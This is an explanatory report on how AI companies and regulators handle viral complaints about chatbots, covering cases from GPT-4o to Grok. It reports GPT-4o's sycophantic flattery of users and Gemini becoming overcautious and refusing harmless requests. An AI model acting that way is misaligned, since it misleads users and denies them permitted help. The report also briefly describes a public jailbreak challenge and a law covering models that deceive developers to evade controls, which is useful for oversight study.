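A screenshot rarely shows the model version, the settings or the earlier messages, and the system may change before an engineer investigates. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt two days after it finished releasing an update that made the model's answers flattering. Anyone who tried to reproduce a flattering answer the morning after that change was using a different system, so a company needs to keep a working copy of the old one.

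To investigate a complaint, a company also needs to see the conversation behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits when its engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, these limits protected privacy but kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to find several bugs. Engineers may therefore be unable to open a conversation even after part of it has gone viral. Anthropic asks users to report bad answers with a command or the thumbs-down button.

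In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problem. It eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, as it reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What it did |
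|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 – April 7 | Made the tool seem less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Caused forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Lowered the quality of code |

The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as customers.

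An engineer who fails to reproduce a complaint learns little unless the test used the same version, settings and kind of session as the user's. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online made the repairs possible. Someone who posted only that Claude had become stupid would have helped much less.

### Searching real conversations

The 2025 bugs show why a company should count affected users as well as affected requests. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. An adjustment on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

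At an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error if each request carries the same independent risk. In this case, once a message went to the wrong server, the system tended to send that user's later messages there too. The risks were therefore not independent, and some people got poor answers repeatedly while others got none. Users who complained and users who called the complaints nonsense could both have been describing their own experience accurately.

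Server logs record where a request went, so nobody had to read the conversations to count these errors. Flattery or bad medical advice is harder to count because a person or a program has to judge what the chatbot wrote. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis. *Clio* (2024) describes how the tool uses AI to find patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them.

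In the tool Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. After a viral post about a wrong dose of medicine, the company could ask how many conversations mentioned a child's dose and in how many of those Claude had asked for the child's weight.

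The answer could still be wrong. Anthropic (2026) warned that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Its own staff refine their questions over several weeks. In a pilot that spring, outside researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats instead, and some that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Errors can also arise when a model judges its own behaviour, because a model that doesn't recognise flattery may both produce it and fail to count it.

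The sample may also miss the people who complained. Anthropic excluded business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans from the pilot, as well as developers who connect their own software to Claude. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

Privacy rules also limit what companies can detect. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that each result must represent many different users, and that Clio never examines one person's behaviour. Clio therefore cannot confirm an individual complaint, and it may overlook a rare fault. For example, if it dropped any group of fewer than 50 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000 and be left out of the results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and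 Kairouz, 2026) found that tools of this kind can leak private details even with such rules, a risk that Anthropic acknowledged and is trying to reduce.

Usage data can measure a change more reliably than a rate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that a new version of GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. Software that catches half of such replies will give the wrong rate, but the percentage drop will be right if it catches half both before and after the update. If the update made bad replies subtler, the software would miss more of them, and the improvement would look larger than it was.

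### Rating the severity and limiting the harm

Experts often disagree about how bad a reply is. For the same project, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies to people in serious distress. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. A company should therefore ask several experts to rate a shocking reply and record where they differ.

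Writing a severity scale before a scandal also helps companies avoid rating a flaw by its number of reposts. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies accept reports of flaws. Only four of the most active companies had a severity scale made for AI. Google, for example, rates a flaw's impact and probability separately.

A scale for rating harms can omit an entire type of harm. Before April 2025, OpenAI's checks on a model's personality could not easily stop a release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial had gone well.

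A company can limit harm before it has finished investigating. Anthropic could not reproduce one of its 2025 bugs on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the suspect change there as a precaution. That was sensible because undoing the change had little downside.

### Finding the cause, testing for it and telling people

To find what had lowered the quality of Claude Code's work, Anthropic removed lines from the tool's standing instructions and measured the effect of each. One line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested the line for weeks before the release and found no harm. When it ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic deleted the line. The earlier tests had been too narrow, much like Twitter's 200 comparisons of faces.

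Companies usually add a test for the fault they just repaired. After a bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters. OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release checks, and later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. These tests should stop the same fault from returning unnoticed, but the next fault may be very different. Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use, which could reveal a problem that nobody has posted about.

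Publishing an explanation doesn't always calm people. Anthropic explained the Claude Code problems on April 23, seven weeks after the first harmful change. By then some customers had cancelled, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies, and that one user thanked the company for the explanation but still did not trust it. Even so, an account that gives dates and causes is better than an apology, because users can compare it with their own bad sessions.

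### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tested the app with 44 images eight years later. The app found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection.

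Blocking the gorilla label in Google Photos was a reasonable emergency measure. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search their photos for gorillas, and another mistake would repeat an old racist insult. Google gave much the same reason in 2023 for keeping the block.

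But the block only stopped the app from showing the label and did not fix the underlying fault. Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to test it before release. Google worked on the technology afterwards, but users could not judge the results because the app no longer showed the label. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suspected that the software could now tell the animals from people but that Google feared another error would damage its reputation. If he was right, the outrage was keeping a feature switched off after the fault had been fixed; otherwise, the block was hiding a fault that might affect other products.

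Years after the Photos scandal, Google's Nest security camera made a similar error, which blocking a label in the Photos app could not have prevented. During internal testing, the camera misidentified some Black people as animals, and Google fixed the problem before customers could use the feature.

It is unclear whether Google has since lifted the block on primates. Photos still seems to refuse some other searches, though people can sometimes get around this just by using a related word. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "weed" but found the same pictures by searching for "hemp". The site blamed Google's safety filters, though Google had not yet confirmed this.

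Google could have kept the gorilla label hidden from users while continuing to test it internally and publishing its error rates by skin tone. It could then have set an error rate at which it would restore the label, so that the emergency measure had a defined end.

### Corrections that overshoot

In February 2024, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, posted inaccurate historical pictures it had made, such as Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped the chatbot from making images of people three weeks after introducing the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known failings of earlier image generators and to suit users all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for instance, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

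Google tuned the model to show a range of people but failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan, a senior vice president, did not attribute the tuning to any particular outcry, so this is better evidence that corrections overshoot than that public anger causes them to overshoot.

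An average score can hide this kind of mistake. In a hypothetical example, 95% of requests leave people's ethnicity open and 5% specify or imply it. A correction raises the share of suitable pictures from 60% to 90% in the first group but lowers it from 90% to 30% in the second. The overall share still rises from about 62% to 87%, so the company may think the correction succeeded. To catch the problem, the company has to score requests that the correction should change separately from those it should leave alone.

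Google began letting users generate images of people again that August, about six months later, starting with paying users and requests in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

Claude Code is a clearer case of a complaint leading to an overcorrection. Users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the tool appeared to freeze. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in March, and users then complained that Claude was less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even though Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored the higher default in April after customers said they would rather get better answers by default and choose the faster setting for simple tasks. The first complaint was accurate, but it came from people who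 had experienced the delay, and it couldn't show how much quality other users would give up to avoid it.

### What public pressure removes, and what it may delay

Public pressure can lead a company to withdraw a feature before anyone has usage figures. On July 30, 2026, Google added a button to Google Earth that let users create AI images based on its satellite and aerial pictures. It removed the button the next day. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that journalists had used the tool to fake images of an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran. Google first replied that the images carried invisible watermarks, which do little to help someone who sees a picture on social media and never checks it.

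As with Meta's Muse Image that same month, critics could judge the main danger from what the feature was designed to do. Some of them were specialists who use satellite images to verify reports from wars, so their arguments deserved more weight than the number of reposts. But one day was too short to weigh the danger against the benefit to the mapping professionals who Google said had found the tool useful. People had already spread fake satellite images before the button existed, so removing it could make them harder to produce and less convincing but could not end them.

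A scandal may also take engineers away from less visible work. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI's staff worked through a weekend on GPT-4o. Neither company listed the work its staff put off, so it's unclear whether this delayed work on other safety problems. News coverage of COVID-19 did crowd out coverage of other risks, but newspapers have limited space, whereas a company can hire more people or move them from less urgent projects. A safety team could measure any delays by recording which tasks it postpones during each scandal and for how long.

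### Asking for better evidence

Some companies invite complaints in a form that engineers can use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for outsiders who investigate in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company it concerns. The standard reports would include details that a screenshot usually lacks. Legal protection matters because a company's terms of service may forbid the tests that reveal a fault.

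Few AI companies were ready to handle public complaints in August 2025. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies they studied had no public way to report a flaw, and 40% offered rewards for reports, known as bug bounties. Only 18% had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Of those companies, 67% offered researchers legal protection, compared with 18% of companies whose policies didn't mention AI. Across all 264 companies, including those with no policy, roughly one in five offered it.

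Most of these schemes come from computer security, and they cover stolen data much better than bad advice. The policies that mentioned access to other people's data always accepted reports about it. But companies invited reports in only 10 of 22 mentions of harmful or insecure output, 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and 1 of 7 mentions of hallucinations. They said such behaviour was expected, had no effect on security, or was impossible to reproduce or fix. Someone who found Google's advice to eat rocks would have had little to gain from a typical bounty scheme. Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined were about unsafe content, so viral posts partly cover problems that the companies' own schemes leave out.

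Bounties can help uncover bias in AI systems when a company asks for reports of it. In August 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding further biases in its photo-cropping software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the software tended to prefer people who looked young and slim and had light or warm skin. Another entry found that it favoured English text over Arabic. The viral tests had concentrated on race and gender, but entrants also examined age and language without public anger about either.

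In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to break a new set of safeguards. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The company learned roughly how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, which a viral jailbreak doesn't show because it comes with no record of failed attempts. But entrants look for the flaws that the rules reward, so a prize for jailbreaks would not have revealed that GPT-4o was overly agreeable.

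Opt-in early testing might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update before release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to let some volunteers try some new versions early and comment on them. If 1,000 volunteers each had 20 conversations, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them would encounter a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but only a 2% chance for a fault that appears in one in a million. They would also have to recognise the fault. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and if OpenAI asked them only whether they liked the model, it could repeat the mistake it made with its user trial.

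### Do companies wait for an outcry?

Some evidence supports critics' suspicion that companies ignore reports of problems until the public notices. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Piao and colleagues recount that researchers told several companies that invisible characters could fool their language software, but the researchers received little response and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

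Companies can be slow to respond to complaints without being indifferent to them. Anthropic said that when the first Claude bug affected 0.8% of requests, the extra complaints would have been hard to tell from those in an ordinary bad week. Private warnings also sometimes work, as they did with the Nest camera. These successes rarely make the news, so public cases probably exaggerate how often companies ignore private reports.

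Only about a quarter of the 264 companies had a policy that said how soon they would respond to a report, and these policies don't show whether the companies met their deadlines. To address the suspicion that they handle publicized faults faster, companies could publish how long they took to reply to and repair faults of equal severity, with and without press coverage. If the publicized faults were consistently handled faster, critics would have a strong case.

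Users already choose where to complain based on how they expect companies to respond. Alciné thought a tweet would get the problem fixed faster than a private report, and a Google engineer replied within 90 minutes, according to *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*, a news story reposted on time.graphics. When a private report takes weeks to get an answer, people have good reason to post publicly first. The company then has to start its investigation with a screenshot, which is worse evidence than the full conversation.

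## How regulators respond to public outrage

A regulator that learns of a fault from a viral post starts with the same screenshot as the company, but it can also demand internal records, block a service or impose a fine. Most of these powers depend on a legal duty that existed before the scandal. Public anger can justify using some of them within days, but others require evidence that viral posts cannot provide.

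### Four decisions and the evidence they need

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Main cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | One credible example and a law that may apply | Staff time, and delay to quieter cases |
| Restrict a product for a time | A severe harm that is likely to continue, and a restriction that would stop much of it | Users lose a useful service |
| Punish a company | Proof that it broke a duty in force at the time | An unjust penalty, or one that a court overturns |
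| Write a lasting rule | Facts about the whole class of products, and reasons to think the rule would work | Years of cost for little benefit, or new harms |

An inquiry needs the least evidence because its purpose is to find more. A regulator that insisted on knowing a system's error rate before asking for the company's records might never get it, since often only the company has the data.

A temporary restriction can be right even if a grave harm is probably rare, just as a company can be right to pause a feature. But the regulator should say at the start what would end the restriction. Otherwise, it may stay in place because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it.

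Outrage should count for almost nothing when a regulator decides whether a company broke the law, because legal conduct can infuriate millions of people and violations can go unnoticed.

A lasting rule passed in response to a scandal binds companies that had no part in it. One company's failure shows what can go wrong, but legislators need to know whether the same failure happens at other companies and what preventing it would cost. If they object to a practice in itself, such as using AI to undress people in photos without their consent, they can ban it without knowing how common it is, but they still need evidence that the ban would reduce it.

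### What authorities did about Grok

Grok publicly posted millions of sexualized pictures, so regulators did not need special access to see the problem. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12.

Ofcom could move this fast because the duties already existed, so it didn't need a new law or a count of images to start asking questions. Since March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. They must also update their risk assessment before making any significant change to the service.

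The same law stopped Ofcom from going further. In February, Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers pictures that users can share with each other, but not pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, although it was still considering whether that service broke rules on age checks for pornography. The outcry led to an investigation within a week, but only where the Act imposed a duty.

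Ministers were under pressure too. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, urged Ofcom to use its full powers and promised to ban nudification apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. She also promised to urgently bring into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, which took effect on February 6. Parliament had passed that offence in 2025, so the outcry hastened a rule that legislators had debated before the scandal.

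Indonesia and Malaysia went straight to blocking the chatbot Grok. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that they were the first countries to do so. The Philippines followed. Malaysia suspended Grok on January 11 and restored it nearly two weeks later, after confirmation that X had added safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia lifted its block "conditionally" on February 1, after X gave a written commitment.

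The evidence was strong enough for a temporary restriction. The harm was severe and continuing, and a picture is very hard to erase once strangers have copied it. But blocking the whole chatbot was broader than necessary if a country could make X switch off the editing of real people's photos. Both governments also restored access largely on the company's assurances. Fontana and colleagues still found confirmed cases in conversations from late February and March, so a sample of Grok's recent output would have been a better basis than those assurances for lifting a block.

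None of these formal actions can be credited with the first reduction. X limited image generation to paying users on January 8, a day before Ofcom's deadline and before either block. Ofcom's private contact, the public anger, or fear of what other governments would do may have contributed, but nobody outside X can tell how much each mattered.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14. Two days later, the office demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the material (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). On January 23, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general made similar demands. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* notes that the group recognised similar problems on other AI platforms but thought Grok deserved special attention,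 partly because it made such pictures easy to produce and publish. That justifies starting with Grok, but regulators should look at other tools too, because a private app can produce the same pictures without causing a public scandal.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists a duty to submit a special risk assessment before adding features that could greatly change a platform's risks. The Commission had questioned X about Grok the previous September, partly over antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

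### Why punishment takes longer

Eleven months after the outcry, the main cases had produced no fine.

| Authority | First formal step | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation of X, January 12 | Open on October 14, narrowed to illegal content and complaints about it |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, January 26 | Still pending on December 3 |
| Malaysia | Block, January 11 | Lifted in late January |
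| Indonesia | Block, January 10 | Lifted on conditions, February 1 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, November 23 | Newly filed |

Part of the delay comes from fair process, because Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional notice and let X reply before it decides. It ran its own tests in February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Its investigators also found that some users who had not proved their age could open pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the inquiry. X fixed the problem once Ofcom raised it.

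Another Commission case suggests that the wait is normal. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding about scam advertisements, on December 3, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The simplest charge against X, that it left Grok out of its risk reports, may not require counting pictures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, and that one report classed the spread of child abuse material as low risk. If Grok belonged in those reports, the Commission can prove the omission from the documents. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X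 or connected closely enough that X had to assess its risks.

Waiting for proof is harder to defend when people need protection now. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in a letter (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) that Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for an interim court order against a service as for a final one. He suggested letting Ofcom apply for an interim order on reasonable suspicion if the danger is urgent and serious, or giving it a new power to require interim action itself. The first change would fit the distinction between restriction and punishment well, since a judge would still decide. The second would be faster but riskier, because the officials under public pressure would also decide whether to act on it.

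Regulators can also fail to collect the fines they impose. Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act by October, worth over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, or less than 2% of the amount. Most of the providers that hadn't paid were small overseas sites, so X, which is easier to pursue, might pay.

The American lawsuits rest on ordinary consumer protection laws. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism, so the publicity helped produce evidence as well as anger. Virginia alleges that X misled people in January about its new safeguards, and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total would depend on how many violations the state proves at trial. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company told the Associated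 Press it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. A court can compare that statement with the dates and the company's logs.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, showed in 2023 that a regulator can restrict a chatbot without waiting for widespread public anger. On March 20, a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check whether users were old enough. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

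Like Ofcom, the Garante relied on an existing law, in its case the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In April it published a list of conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age confirmation. Setting conditions was better than an open-ended ban because OpenAI knew what it had to do. The loudest complaints were about the order itself, which Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called disproportionate.

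The Garante's quick action in 2023 didn't ensure that its later fine would survive in court. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment doesn't prove that the 2023 restriction was a mistake, because an emergency order depends on the risk at the time, while a fine requires proof of a breach.

Economists have measured some effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky reported that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the ban rose. In a later paper covering more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that less experienced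 Italians' work improved in the short term, but they also found a decline in routine work by experienced ones. The overall effect on programmers is therefore uncertain. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones.

None of these studies measured how many children stopped using ChatGPT because of the order or how much personal data it protected. Those were the order's intended benefits, so the studies cover only one side of a cost-benefit analysis.

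### The case against rules made under pressure

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, made the classic argument against letting public alarm set priorities. Breyer wrote that public fear pushes Congress to demand action, and that regulators facing scientific uncertainty then adopt cautious assumptions that seem to confirm the fear. The results include priorities that depend on which danger happened to attract attention, and huge spending to remove the last traces of one risk while larger risks remain.

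Breyer's best-known example comes from a case about a toxic waste site in a New Hampshire swamp where no children played. After most of the cleanup was done, the parties argued over whether to spend another $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. Burning it would increase the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of dirt there from 70 to 245.

For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems. They found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than their own estimates of risk. The agency put a great deal of effort into toxic waste sites but little into indoor radon, which the staff ranked among the most serious problems.

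Breyer also used weaker evidence, including a table in which the cost of preventing one death varied enormously from rule to rule. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling showed in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) that several of the most extreme figures came from an economist who had cut the agencies' estimates of lives saved and discounted deaths far in the future. Some of the rules had never taken effect. Regulators' priorities can still be erratic, but the table exaggerated the problem.

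Dutch officials use the term "risk regulation reflex" for the habit of answering each accident with a new rule, whatever it costs. In *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert* (2012), Ira Helsloot and Annelies Schmidt argued that politicians overestimate how much safety people demand after an accident, and that specialists in a single risk add to the pressure. If they are right, a minister who promises that something "must never happen again" may be offering more safety than the public demands. This would fit the finding that people who read angry tweets overestimate how angry the writers are.

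Kuran and Sunstein proposed several remedies for laws that grow out of availability cascades, in which a belief spreads because others seem to hold it. They called for outside experts to review agency proposals, better protection for officials from sudden public demands, a public database comparing risks, and a requirement to weigh costs and benefits.

These remedies suit lasting rules much better than emergencies. An expert panel that took six months to compare Grok with other dangers would have been useless in January 2026. Comparing risks also requires exposure figures, which AI companies mostly do not share. Without them, an agency could produce an analysis that looks precise but is based on invented numbers.

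### When nobody is watching

Public pressure may correct a bias in favour of companies. A company facing a costly rule has a strong reason to hire lobbyists and attend every hearing, while the thousands of people the rule would protect may each gain too little to bother. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid no attention, and had much less influence when voters cared.

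The Grok scandal offers some support, though it is only one case. The Commission had asked about Grok four months earlier, and regulators had been able to question X's reports, but this quiet process did not prevent the scandal.

Public attention does not necessarily make regulators less deferential. Robodebt received plenty of press coverage, but the government ended the policy only when it faced likely defeat in court.

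### How hurried rules have worked

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is often cited as a warning against hasty legislation. Parliament passed it within weeks of several dog attacks in 1991, restricting four types of dog. In *Does the dangerous dogs act protect against animal attacks* (1996), doctors at an Aberdeen hospital compared dog bites before the Act with those two years later. Breeds considered dangerous caused about 6% of bites before the Act and 11% afterwards. The numbers were too small to show that the Act made matters worse, but other dogs caused most bites in both periods, so even a perfect ban on the restricted types could have prevented very few.

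The law that followed the Firestone scandal did better. Congress passed the TREAD Act less than three months after the August 2000 recall. The Act led to a requirement for tyre pressure warnings in new cars, and a 2012 evaluation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that cars with these warnings were about 56% less likely to have a severely underinflated tyre. The Act also made manufacturers send the agency regular figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and production, the last of which supply some of the exposure data that complaint counts lack.

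But the agency still overlooked a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars that compensation officials later linked to 124 deaths. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed poor checking of the companies' data, badly trained staff and other failings. Requiring companies to report doesn't ensure that regulators have the time or skill to review the reports.

Laws on companion chatbots came after lawsuits in which parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to help, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom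 vetoed a stricter bill, saying that it might amount to a ban on teenagers' use of chatbots, so public pressure was not enough to get the stricter bill enacted.

The crisis protocols address a grave and plausible danger with fairly little burden. The case for reminding users that chatbots are not human is weaker. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that most users already know this, and that repeating it could distress someone who turned to a chatbot because they felt alone. California will not require operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services until July 2027. Operators will not have to report how many users were in danger, so the figures will not show what share of those users got help.

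Local pauses on data centres are easier to justify when they are temporary. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a secretive project near their drinking water wells. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have since paused construction. A year gives a town time to find out how much water and power a site would use at its peak and who would pay for new power lines. If officials learn nothing in that year, they have only delayed the decision, and the developer may build in a town that scrutinises the project less.

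Europe's ban on nudification is the clearest lasting result of the Grok scandal. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers companies that sell a system without reasonable safety measures against such use (Law Society Gazette, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

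Luccioni and LaCroix argue that policy on "AI" must fail because the word has no single meaning. The nudification ban largely avoids this problem by specifying the prohibited act. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another law when it had yet to enforce the DSA. This objection is sound for Grok on X, but standalone apps are a good reason for another law because the DSA's rules for very large platforms may not cover them.

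The same package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Legislators thus acted within a year to ban a harm that had caused a scandal, but postponed the rules on a less publicized one by 16 months. The delay had other causes, notably late technical standards, but few people opposed it on social media.

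### Reports that do not depend on going viral

Laws that make companies report incidents could tell regulators about harms that the public never sees.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice waits for the postponed high-risk rules |
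| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

The European definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, the reporting duty applies to the most capable ones, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

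California's law has a much higher threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its "critical safety incidents" include injuries or deaths from loss of control of a model or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's pictures would have qualified. Because the law addresses disasters, it cannot replace public complaints about ordinary products.

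Neither law requires companies to publish each report. California's Office of Emergency Services must issue anonymized annual summaries from January 1, 2027. Confidentiality may encourage frank reports, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies leave out embarrassing cases. Legislators could ask for exposure figures with every report so the summaries could give rates as well as totals.

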